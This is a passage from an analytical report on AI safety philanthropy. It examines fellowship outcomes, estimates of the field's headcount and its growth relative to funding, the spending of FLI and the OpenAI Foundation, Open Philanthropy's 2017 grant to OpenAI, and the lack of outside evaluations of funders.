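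About 1.4% of the 2024 respondents chose capabilities, or one for every 56 in alignment. A commenter from MATS later gave a much less favorable ratio from its career records of eight alumni in safety to one in capabilities. If 75% work in safety, that ratio implies that about 9% work in capabilities. The survey may have missed some alumni in capabilities, or alumni may have changed jobs since. A quick and partly subjective count across the nine fellowships found about 30 people, or 4.5%, at leading AI companies outside their safety teams.

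The main reply is that safety has far fewer people, so each one matters more. Another commenter illustrated this with invented numbers. If there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and a program sends 500 people to each side, safety grows by 50% and capabilities by 5%. The ratio of capabilities researchers to safety researchers falls from ten to one to seven to one. Every estimate of what MATS alumni do is much more favorable to safety than an even split, so the reply is strong if most researchers on each side contribute about equally.

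This argument is weaker if a few people can have a very large effect. One critic in the same discussion argued that concern about AI risk helped create DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and that this could outweigh everything else such efforts had achieved. Others replied that the same efforts also created the field of AI safety, and that so much money now goes into AI that a few more recruits would barely speed it up. The point about money is a better defense of today's fellowships than of what happened a decade ago.

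It is also hard to tell from a job title whether someone works on safety, because work that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can both reduce some risks and improve the product. Anthropic's program began as a pilot for 10 to 15 fellows in AI safety research. By September 2026 it also offered tracks in machine-learning systems and performance and in reinforcement learning, according to USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026). Fellows in those tracks may work on safety too, but the program's overall numbers will become harder to interpret.

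Anthropic pays for its own fellowship, so donors lose nothing when it hires over a third of the fellows. At MATS, donors pay for training that AI companies would otherwise have to provide. The companies contribute mentors' time and some computing credits. MATS valued the credits from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI at $255,000 from 2024 to early 2026, less than 1% of the $27.1 million it received in cash donations in 2024 and 2025. A funder that values safety teams inside companies may consider the training worth paying for. Otherwise, it could ask the companies to pay for the fellows they hire.

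## How AI safety staff and research output grew compared with its funding

Stephen McAleese has twice counted the people who work on AI safety, in *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022) and *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*. His rounded total, in full-time equivalents, almost tripled in three years.

| | 2022 | 2025 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical research | 300 | 600 | 26% |
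| Policy, governance, advocacy and other work | 100 | 500 | 71% |
| All | 400 | 1,100 | 40% |

The yearly rate for the whole field is (1,100 ÷ 400)^(1/3) − 1, or 40%.

McAleese listed every organization he could find and used team pages, LinkedIn and publications to estimate how many people at each worked on AI safety. In 2022 he also asked some of the staff, and he gave a range for each group, with the low ends adding up to 140 people and the high ends to 761. In 2025 he found organizations through web searches, an AI research tool and data from Ryan Kidd of MATS, and he called each final number an intuitive guess.

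80,000 Hours also estimated about 400 people for 2022, with a 90% interval of 200 to 1,000. According to *New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people working*, that figure averages three estimates, one of them adapted from McAleese's. Leaving his out gives about 460, so the two sources would still roughly agree if 80,000 Hours hadn't used his estimate.

Nobody appears to have published a comparable count for 2026. The figure of 1,400 that Marcus Abramovitch used to judge the shortage of grantmakers was an extrapolation. A new count would be useful because training programs have grown so much. One rough estimate puts the number of people finishing technical AI safety fellowships in 2026 at 2,000 to 2,500, about twice as many as worked in the whole field a year earlier.

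### How the list changed between the two counts

Some of the growth comes from McAleese finding organizations he had missed before. His published tables make it possible to separate this from hiring.

| | Technical | Other | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups named in 2022: staff in 2022 | 197 | 76 | 273 |
| The same groups: staff in 2025 | 223 | 166 | 389 |
| Groups that existed by 2022 but were not on that list: staff in 2025 | 143 | 128 | 271 |
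| Groups founded since 2022: staff in 2025 | 238 | 195 | 433 |
| All groups in 2025 | 604 | 489 | 1,093 |

Total staff at the technical groups McAleese named in 2022 grew by only 13% in three years. Anthropic's safety staff rose from 15 to 40 and Apart Research's from 4 to 30. But the Future of Humanity Institute closed, and McAleese's estimate for the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley fell from 25 to 10. Most of the technical growth came from new organizations, such as the British government's AI Security Institute, METR and Goodfire.

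A quarter of the people on the 2025 list worked for organizations that already existed in 2022 but weren't on the earlier list. If those organizations had employed as many people in 2022 as in 2025, the field would have grown by about 26% a year instead of 40%. The 26% figure is probably too low, because some of them grew a lot. MATS, for example, had no permanent full-time staff when it began and has 20 on the 2025 list.

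Another change has the opposite effect, because the 2022 total includes about 90 people outside the listed groups, mostly independent researchers, doctoral students and trainees, and the 2025 list includes hardly any. Excluding them, and not correcting for missing organizations, would put growth at 59% a year. The published 40% is a reasonable middle figure, but it could easily be off by 15 percentage points either way.

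The growth in policy and governance is the least certain. In 2025 McAleese added the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute, which both existed before the first count and work on much more than catastrophic risks. He also listed 25 people at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, but a researcher there thought that perhaps a quarter of them did relevant work.

Both counts also leave out many people, such as university researchers who spend half the week making language models more reliable but don't belong to an AI safety group. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI said the center had about 18 technical FTE, compared with the 10 on the list, and that the list was missing several Chinese groups. Another commenter noted that McAleese's figures for past years keep rising as he finds more groups, and suggested that the current total might be too low by a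 factor of 1.5 to 2. If the counts for both years were too low by the same proportion, the growth rate would not change.

Safety staff at the large AI companies are hard to count from outside. McAleese lists 75 people at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in 2022, and 110 at those companies and Meta in 2025. Olson (2026) made a rough estimate of the companies' safety staff in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*. According to Mentat, an online summary of the column, the total was 373, or 3.4% of the companies' employees, and the column doesn't define a safety job. Different definitions probably explain more of the difference between 110 and 373 than hiring in the six months between the two estimates.

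### Why the fitted growth rates are lower

McAleese also fitted curves to his data for 2010 to 2025 and got slower growth, 21% a year for technical staff and about 30% for non-technical staff. This is mainly because he gave every organization its 2025 staff in every year since its founding, so he counts 30 safety researchers at DeepMind in 2010, the year it began. This overstates past staff and understates growth. Under the same assumption, the field had 386 technical FTE in 2022 and that number grew only 16% a year afterward, all of it from new organizations.

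For his 2022 post, he had instead assumed that each group grew steadily from its founding, and found growth of 28% a year. That model predicted 484 full-time-equivalent technical staff for 2025, about 20% fewer than he later counted.

A commenter compared the fitted growth rate of 21% a year with growth of 30% to 40% a year among researchers who make AI more capable, and inferred that safety was falling behind. Comparing the two counts directly gives 26% a year, which makes the gap look smaller.

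### Staff growth and funding growth

Coefficient Giving's published series on AI safety funding starts in 2024, too late to calculate staff elasticity (growth in staff divided by growth in funding) from the 2022 headcount. Its figures for all commitments to reducing catastrophic risks go back further.

In the 18 months to January 2023, Open Philanthropy's listed grants in this category came to about $235 million, or $157 million a year. In 2025, as Coefficient Giving, it committed $416 million ($351 million to AI safety and $65 million to biosecurity), 166% more than the earlier annual rate. McAleese's total grew by 175%, which gives an elasticity with respect to funding of about 1.1.

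Small changes in what is counted alter this result a great deal.

| Money counted | Growth in money | Elasticity: all listed staff (+175%) | Elasticity: without large AI companies (+205%) | Elasticity: allowing for groups missed in 2022 (+101%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, 2022 to 2025 | 166% | 1.1 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| The same, plus the FTX Future Fund in 2022 | 44% | 4.0 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
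| Open Philanthropy, 2022 to 2024 | 26% | 6.6 | 7.8 | 3.8 |

Counting the FTX Future Fund's $132 million, which was for several causes, nearly doubles the starting figure and makes later growth look much smaller. But some recipients never got the money, and others had to return it. Excluding it is therefore better for judging what later grants paid for, although it may have funded some of the jobs in the 2022 headcount.

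The last row of the table allows for hiring time. McAleese made his second count in September 2025, when few organizations can have hired much with that year's grants. The 2024 commitments may match his count better, but they were only 26% higher than in 2022. An elasticity of 6.6 would mean that an added worker cost less than a sixth of the old average, which isn't believable. Other funders, companies and governments probably paid for much of the growth.

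Governments paid for some of this growth. The 2025 list includes 135 people at the British AI Security Institute, the European AI Office and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation, none of which existed in 2022. Outside these three bodies and the large AI companies, staff grew by 163%, which makes the elasticity in the first row almost exactly 1.

The 166% growth in funding is also uncertain. The 2022 figure comes from a public database that omits some grants, so funding may have grown less. But AI probably accounts for a larger share of catastrophic-risk grants than it did in 2022, so funding for AI safety alone may have grown more.

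A longer comparison, using only money for AI, gives a lower elasticity. By one estimate, spending on catastrophic risks from AI was around $50 million in 2020, and the main funders committed roughly $510 million in 2025. If the field grew by 28% a year from 2020 to 2022, it had about 244 people in 2020, and the elasticity is 0.4. But this compares money spent with money committed, which exaggerates the growth in funding.

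We can't tell from these estimates whether the field used its money efficiently. The most defensible ones range from 0.4 to 1.2. The high end would mean that staff kept pace with funding, and the low end would mean that each added worker cost more than twice the old average. The evidence is clearer for individual organizations because they publish their own staff numbers.

### Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology

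In January 2019 Open Philanthropy recommended $55 million over five years to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. Luke Muehlhauser, the grant investigator, later argued that AI safety had too few grantmakers. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* (2019) describes a center for policy analysis on security and new technologies, a broader scope than AI safety.

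| | Full-time staff | Reports since founding |
|---|---|---|
| December 2018 | 2 | 0 |
| August 2021 | 50+ | 120+ |
| After three years | 53 | 165 |
| 2023 | 63 | 250+ |

CSET added 51 people in three years, while the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security added 14 in about the same time after its $16 million grant. CSET's grant was twice as large per year, and CSET had no older income to replace. If CSET spent the grant evenly, each added employee cost about $216,000 a year, close to the $245,000 at Johns Hopkins. This is evidence that new organizations don't always absorb money more slowly than established ones.

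CSET had some advantages that a new technical lab might lack. It belonged to a university with a large security studies program, and 78 students worked there in its first three years. It could also hire lawyers, data scientists, translators and former officials, most of whom didn't need to know anything about AI safety beforehand.

About 42 of the 95 staff CSET employed in those three years had left by the end, including its founding director, Jason Matheny, who moved to the White House. One of CSET's aims was to prepare people for careers in government, so it would not count all of these departures as losses. Nineteen former staff and students had taken public service jobs by then.

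In August 2021 Open Philanthropy increased the grant by $42 million, which brought CSET's total funding to more than $100 million for 2019 to 2025. Staff growth then slowed to about 9% a year. The extra money seems mostly to have kept the center running longer. CSET (2023) reported 63 full-time staff and a plan to find a wider range of funders.

CSET's *Annual Report 2025* claims that CSET quickly became the largest AI policy research organization in the world. Yet McAleese counts only 10 of its staff as working on AI safety in 2022 and 20 in 2025, and one commenter thought even 10 was too many. CSET received one of the largest early grants in Open Philanthropy's AI program, but the grant therefore adds little to the field's headcount. Counting the whole grant as AI safety funding but only those 10 people as AI safety staff would wrongly suggest that CSET absorbed the money badly.

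### Technical groups

FAR.AI grew from about 10 researchers in 2022 to 15 in 2025, when it received more than $30 million in commitments. In *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, published in January 2026, it said it would grow to at least 30 researchers within a year. It also planned a technical governance team, a third yearly workshop and a program for at least 20 fellows a year, so the number of researchers will reflect only part of the spending.

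McAleese estimates that Redwood Research had 12 people in 2022 and 10 in 2025. Its yearly spending, however, fell by more than three-quarters between 2022 and 2024. Much of the 2022 budget therefore probably went to something other than the researchers he counted, and the same could be true of Redwood's new grant.

### Research output

The number of AI safety papers has grown faster than the number of people working in the field. Of the 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the main machine learning conferences, a language model classified 2,328 as AI safety based on their titles and abstracts.

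| Year | AI safety papers | Share of all accepted papers |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 48 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% |
| 2026, before NeurIPS | 999 | 8.3% |

Between 2022 and 2025 the number of safety papers rose more than 15-fold, while McAleese's count of technical staff only doubled. Dividing papers by staff gives 0.16 conference papers per technical worker in 2022 and 1.24 in 2025. Researchers can't have become eight times as productive in three years, even with help from AI, so most of the new papers must come from people he didn't count.

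The papers' affiliations and acknowledgments support this. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers were connected to a known AI safety organization or funder. In 2026, only 150 of 954 (16%) were. The search probably missed about a tenth of the connections, too few to change the conclusion. Open Philanthropy appears in the acknowledgments of 120 papers since 2019, twelve times as many as the next philanthropic funder but only about 5% of the total. Most of these papers are therefore poor evidence of what donors' money bought, although grants may still have helped indirectly by making the subject respectable or training people who later moved to universities.

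One problem with the classification is that a researcher who has worked on adversarial robustness for years may now describe the same work as AI safety because the label is popular. The model's classifications also depend on an unclear boundary between safety and ordinary reliability research.

Conference counts also miss much of what the funded organizations produce. They include only nine papers on AI control, Redwood's specialty, because a lot of this work appears as preprints, reports and blog posts. Another count, *How much of AI labs' research is safety*, similarly left out at least ten pieces of company research, according to commenters.

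An older count found fewer than 20 alignment preprints and Alignment Forum posts combined in 2017 and over 400 in 2022. McAleese cited it in a discussion of *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* and noted that forum posts had grown much faster than preprints. The combined count is a weak measure of progress because forum posts range from important results to quick, informal thoughts.

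McAleese expected output to grow in proportion to staff. He used Lotka's law, an observed pattern in which a few researchers publish a lot and most publish once:

number of researchers with X publications = C ÷ Xⁿ

Here C is the number who published once, and n was about 2.3 for the Alignment Forum. Doubling C doubles the number of researchers at every level of output, and therefore the total number of publications. This assumes that newcomers are as productive, on average, as the people already there. That assumption may fail when a field adds many juniors and few people to supervise them.

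For policy groups, use by officials is a better measure than publications. CSET says that Congress asked for its recommendations on the CHIPS for America Act, that a 2021 White House report on semiconductor supply chains cited its workforce research extensively, and that it released four interactive data tools in 2023. These are the center's own claims, but anyone can check the citations.

Tools and tests are harder to count. The 2025 list has 100 people across the AI Security Institute, METR and Apollo Research, three organizations founded in 2023 that mainly evaluate AI models. There seems to be no public tally of how many of their tests AI companies or governments use, or how often a result has changed a decision about releasing a model. Such a tally would better measure the value of this work than the count of 55 conference papers on dangerous capabilities.

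### When the 2026 money should show

The published headcount predates nearly all the hiring that the largest grants will pay for. McAleese finished it the month FAR.AI received its main award, two months before Redwood's $36 million grant and ten months before Resolution announced its $160 million. At Johns Hopkins, most of the new staff appeared in the second year of the grant. If AI safety groups hire at that pace, a count in late 2026 would include some of the people hired with 2025 money but few hired with 2026 money. Their papers would take longer, since a researcher who starts in early 2027 is unlikely to have many papers at the major conferences before 2028.

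## Telling idle and wasted money from prudent delay and reasonable bets

Much of the money from the largest AI safety grants is still unspent, and some of the projects will fail. Waiting can be sensible and a reasonable bet can fail, so neither fact shows that a funder chose badly.

Money is idle if it stays unspent while uses above the funder's bar exist. A deliberate reserve is money that a funder keeps for a later use it expects to be better, or to protect against a loss of income. The distinction depends on why the funder is holding the money and whether it prefers that purpose to the best grant it could make now. GiveWell had a clear reason in 2021, when it held back $110 million for uses that would do more good than cash transfers. Money left unspent because nobody has time to read proposals is idle, even if nobody chose the delay. Coefficient Giving probably has some of both, since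 it is short of staff time but also expects to keep declining good proposals to concentrate on its most important bets.

A grant wastes money if a careful grantmaker with the same goal would have refused it or insisted on different terms, given what the funder knew or could easily have found out at the time. BioShield's VaxGen contract was wasteful by this standard, because officials could have learned beforehand that the vaccine was far from ready.

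### The Future of Life Institute's cryptocurrency gift

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks from AI and other powerful technologies and funds research into them, spent only $469,000 in 2020. The next year Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave it cryptocurrency. ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*, which reproduces figures from FLI's tax filings, lists $670.5 million in contributions for 2021, presumably almost all from him.

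The Future of Life Institute (FLI) never had the full recorded value of its contributions to spend. It lost $123.6 million selling assets in 2021, probably because it could not sell so many tokens at the price they had when it received them. That left about $547 million. FLI's *2023 financial statement* lists another $150.8 million in investment losses for 2022. Together the losses came to 41% of the recorded contributions, leaving roughly $396 million for all purposes.

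| Year | Grants to other organizations | FLI's own programs and administration | Total expenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Not separated | Not separated | $16.1M |
| 2022 | $372.7M | $6.3M | $379.0M |
| 2023 | $9.2M | $7.1M | $16.3M |
| 2024 | $7.3M | $10.1M | $17.4M |
| 2025 | $26.7M | $19.5M | $46.2M |

About half of the money FLI granted in 2022 went to two related organizations, so the total for that year alone gives the misleading impression that FLI had spent nearly the whole gift within two years. Kindora's *Future of Life Institute*, a summary of the filings, lists $162.6 million to establish the Lightcone Foundation (a different organization from Lightcone Commons) and $25.0 million for the Future of Life Foundation. FLI's executive director sits on both boards. Lightcone still held $147.7 million at the end of 2022, according to Siviq, another site that summarizes charity filings.

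Lightcone has since passed much of its money back to FLI. Kindora's *Lightcone Foundation* lists grants to FLI of $4.25 million and $21.05 million, and Future of Life Institute's *Audited Financial Statements* record gifts of investments worth exactly those sums in 2023 and 2024. Future of Life Institute's *Financial Statements* show that Lightcone gave FLI a further $45.2 million in 2025, almost all of FLI's income that year. Adding up FLI's expenses since 2021 would therefore count most of this $70.5 million twice, first when it went to Lightcone and again when FLI spent it.

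The Future of Life Institute (FLI) explains in *Finances* that part of Buterin's gift "serves as an endowment" that protects its stability and independence. FLI refuses donations from governments and AI companies, so it has fewer ways to replace lost income than most nonprofits. It also could not have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on its own work in 2021, when it paid its staff and officers $191,000. By 2025 its payroll was $5.0 million.

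But FLI also makes grants, which it can do without a large staff. Holding money back did little harm while other donors were generous, as they were until late 2022. Then FTX collapsed, Open Philanthropy raised its bar for grants, and good projects ran short of funding while Lightcone alone had nearly $150 million. FLI gave other organizations just $16.5 million over the next two years. Lightcone also made grants, but over $20 million of its listed grants went to the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which manages accounts for donors, so some of that money may have remained unspent.

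Keeping a reserve was reasonable, but FLI's explanation doesn't justify giving so little in 2023 and 2024. FLI may have had strict standards or too few people to investigate proposals, but it hasn't published enough about the proposals it rejected for readers to tell which. The case against FLI is weaker if independent charities received and spent the other $185 million of the 2022 grants.

Spending has since sped up. Lightcone's 2025 payment was 31% of what it had held at the end of 2022, far more than a permanent endowment can pay out each year. FLI's grants for 2025 are nearly four times the $7.08 million in the funding totals above, a figure that may leave out grants to affiliated organizations.

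### The OpenAI Foundation's pledge

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, has promised far more than Buterin gave but has published little about how much AI safety groups have received.

| | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Pledged in October 2025 | $25B, with no time frame | Health and AI resilience |
| Pledged in March 2026 | At least $1B within about a year | All programs |
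| Approved in the eight months to early December 2026 | $1B | All programs |
| Paid out of those approvals | Hundreds of millions of dollars | All programs |
| Paid for AI safety | Not published | |

The two pledges appear in WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). The totals for approvals and payments come from 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese news item based on *New York Times* reporting.

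The OpenAI Foundation therefore approved its first $1 billion ahead of schedule. That is 4% of the $25 billion it pledged, and some of it pays for work outside that pledge. In October 2026, for example, the foundation announced $50 million for 163 community nonprofits (OpenAI Foundation, *Supporting Communities*, 2026).

AI safety is part of the OpenAI Foundation's AI resilience program, which also covers young users and biological threats. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) mentions two safety grants among the $7.6 million that the nonprofit gave in 2024: $1 million for an AI safety fund at the Meridian Institute and $950,000 for research at Berkeley. In 2025 the foundation gave about $41 million, but $40.5 million of that went to 208 nonprofits through a program for community organizations, so it can have spent very little on AI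 safety that year. Manifund forecasts $250 million for 2026, which would be an enormous increase.

At the end of 2025 the foundation's interests in OpenAI were worth about $167 billion, made up of $140.2 billion of equity and $26.8 billion of rights to shares (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights*, 2026). To give much faster, the foundation would have to sell or borrow against some of these holdings, and a large sale could lower the share price or weaken its control of the company. Some nonprofits may also not want its money. FLI, for example, refuses donations from companies that build artificial general intelligence.

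It is too early to call the $25 billion idle. The foundation began hiring most of its grantmaking leaders only in March 2026, and by the middle of the year it had two people working on AI safety grants. But it hasn't explained why most of the money should wait or said when it will spend it, so nobody can show that the pledge is late. If other funders are right that good proposals lack money or attention, each further year without an explanation will make it harder to call the unspent money a reserve.

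### Spending early or waiting

Coefficient Giving argues for giving quickly because organizations need time to expand, hire and make plans. It therefore considers money today worth more than the same money in two years. It also expects new donors and wants organizations to be ready for them. FLI's payroll fits the point about needing time, since it took four years to grow to $5 million even though FLI had no shortage of money.

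A funder that waits can earn investment returns, learn which research works and choose from better projects. Suppose it can spend $10 million now, or invest the money for two years at 7% and then make grants that do 20% more good per dollar. The later grants would do as much good as $13.7 million spent today ($10 million × 1.07² × 1.2), so waiting seems clearly better.

Now suppose the early grant would train managers and researchers who make a later $20 million of grants more effective. Those later grants are worth $24 million at today's value. If the early grant improves them by more than about 16%, it adds over $3.7 million and spending now is better. Even if the early grant trains nobody, spending now is still better if there is more than a 27% chance that the later grants will come too late to matter.

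Supporters of spending early and supporters of waiting disagree mainly about whether opportunities improve by themselves. Better AI models made some safety research more productive without any help from donors, which favored waiting. But research managers only gain experience if somebody employs them while they learn. A funder can reasonably pay early for training and new organizations while keeping money for large experiments that better models will make more useful.

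This argument supports steady early spending more than it supports one very large gift. An organization that receives hundreds of millions of dollars before it has a staff will hold most of the money for years.

### Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy awarded $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory just over a year old. It expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership rather than the money. Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy, would join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work with another director. If OpenAI became one of the first organizations to build very advanced AI, some influence over its policies could be worth much more than $30 million of ordinary research.

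Open Philanthropy disclosed serious conflicts of interest in its grant to OpenAI. Two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. These ties gave Karnofsky unusually good information about OpenAI's staff, but they also made it harder for him to judge the grant impartially, and disclosing them doesn't remove that problem.

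Karnofsky got the board seat and kept it until 2021, but there is little public evidence of what he changed. OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019, during his term, and has since become one of the companies racing to build more capable AI. In November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and reinstated him within days. Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy employee who had voted to remove him, left the board. By then the company's employees and investors had more power than its directors appeared to have on paper.

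Critics have called the grant terrible in hindsight and asked for a public account of what went wrong. They argue that it helped a company that increased the danger Open Philanthropy wanted to reduce, and that it made the company look more respectable to people worried about AI. A common reply is that OpenAI had wealthy backers and would have grown anyway. This is convincing for the years after 2019, when Microsoft invested $1 billion, but less so for the period of the grant. WTOP News reports that OpenAI's nonprofit listed $51 million in expenses for 2018. If Open Philanthropy paid in equal installments, its grant covered about a fifth of that amount.

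Open Philanthropy's attempt to gain influence at OpenAI was a reasonable bet given what people knew in 2017. Few organizations were trying to build general AI, and fewer would have offered a safety-minded funder a seat on the board. The terms of its grant are harder to defend, because a careful funder could have foreseen that a board with one friendly member might still change OpenAI's structure or priorities, and that the funder's influence would fade after the last payment. Open Philanthropy could have asked for a say in any restructuring, or made later payments depend on particular safety measures. It announced no such terms, and OpenAI might have refused them.

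The influence may not have ended completely. Christiano, one of the two advisers, joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026. But he is a prominent safety researcher, and the foundation could have chosen him without the grant, so his appointment is weak evidence that the grant worked.

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, doesn't appear to have published a full review of the decision. A review could explain which policies Karnofsky influenced, what terms the two sides discussed and whether the funder would make the same grant again. Some board matters will be confidential, but the funder could still publish its own reasoning.

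Open Philanthropy has also admitted disappointment with its earlier technical AI safety grants, but Berger didn't name the grants in the 2025 review or say what they had failed to produce. An outsider therefore can't tell whether Open Philanthropy backed weak proposals or sound research that led nowhere, which is common and often unavoidable in a new science. A funder that backed weak proposals should choose differently next time, but one that backed sound research may be right to make the same kind of bet again.

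### Who checks the funders

The three fields differ a great deal in how much they let outsiders examine.

| Funder or program | Outside check | What the reviewers examined |
|---|---|---|
| Hewlett and MacArthur, nuclear security | Evaluations by ORS Impact | Whole programs, including their effect on policy |
| United States government, biodefense | Reports by the Government Accountability Office | Contracts, stockpiles and laboratories |
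| Open Philanthropy, biosecurity | None found | Grantees and the funder described their own work |
| Coefficient Giving, AI safety | None found | Its executives reviewed the pace of spending and some past decisions |
| Future of Life Institute, AI safety | Financial audit | Whether the accounts were fair |

No large private funder of AI safety or of work on catastrophic biological risks appears to have published an outside evaluation of a whole program. FLI's audit helps trace money, but it doesn't assess whether grants achieved anything. Manifund's review of six regrants was candid, but a Manifund staff member wrote it.

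Age may be part of the reason. MacArthur's nuclear program had been running for about five years when ORS finished its 2020 evaluation, and most of the AI safety money is newer than that. But Open Philanthropy made both its grant to OpenAI and its first large award to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security in 2017, so evaluators have had plenty of time to examine them.

Without outside evaluations, claims of success rest mostly on examples that funders and grantees choose. Outsiders can easily confirm some of these, such as the number of researchers hired or the publication of a paper. It is much harder for them to check whether a whole program was worth its cost, because they don't know how many similar grants failed. AI safety groups that get most of their income from one funder also have the same reason to hide failures as Hewlett's nuclear grantees did.

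An outside evaluation can still be biased, since the funder may influence whom the evaluators interview, as MacArthur did. Evaluators who know little about AI could also mistake a large number of papers for progress. Still, ORS reached an unfavorable conclusion about MacArthur's program, which would have been awkward for the foundation's own staff to do.

Evaluators could also apply the tests for idle and wasted money, which outsiders mostly can't do. To judge whether money was idle, they would need to read a sample of the proposals a funder declined or never examined. To judge waste, they would need the notes grantmakers wrote before each decision, since people tend to remember their doubts differently once they know the result. A funder could share the proposals and notes in confidence and let the evaluators publish the totals. Even if this cost $2 million, it would be 0.2% of what Coefficient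 Giving expects to commit to AI safety in 2026.
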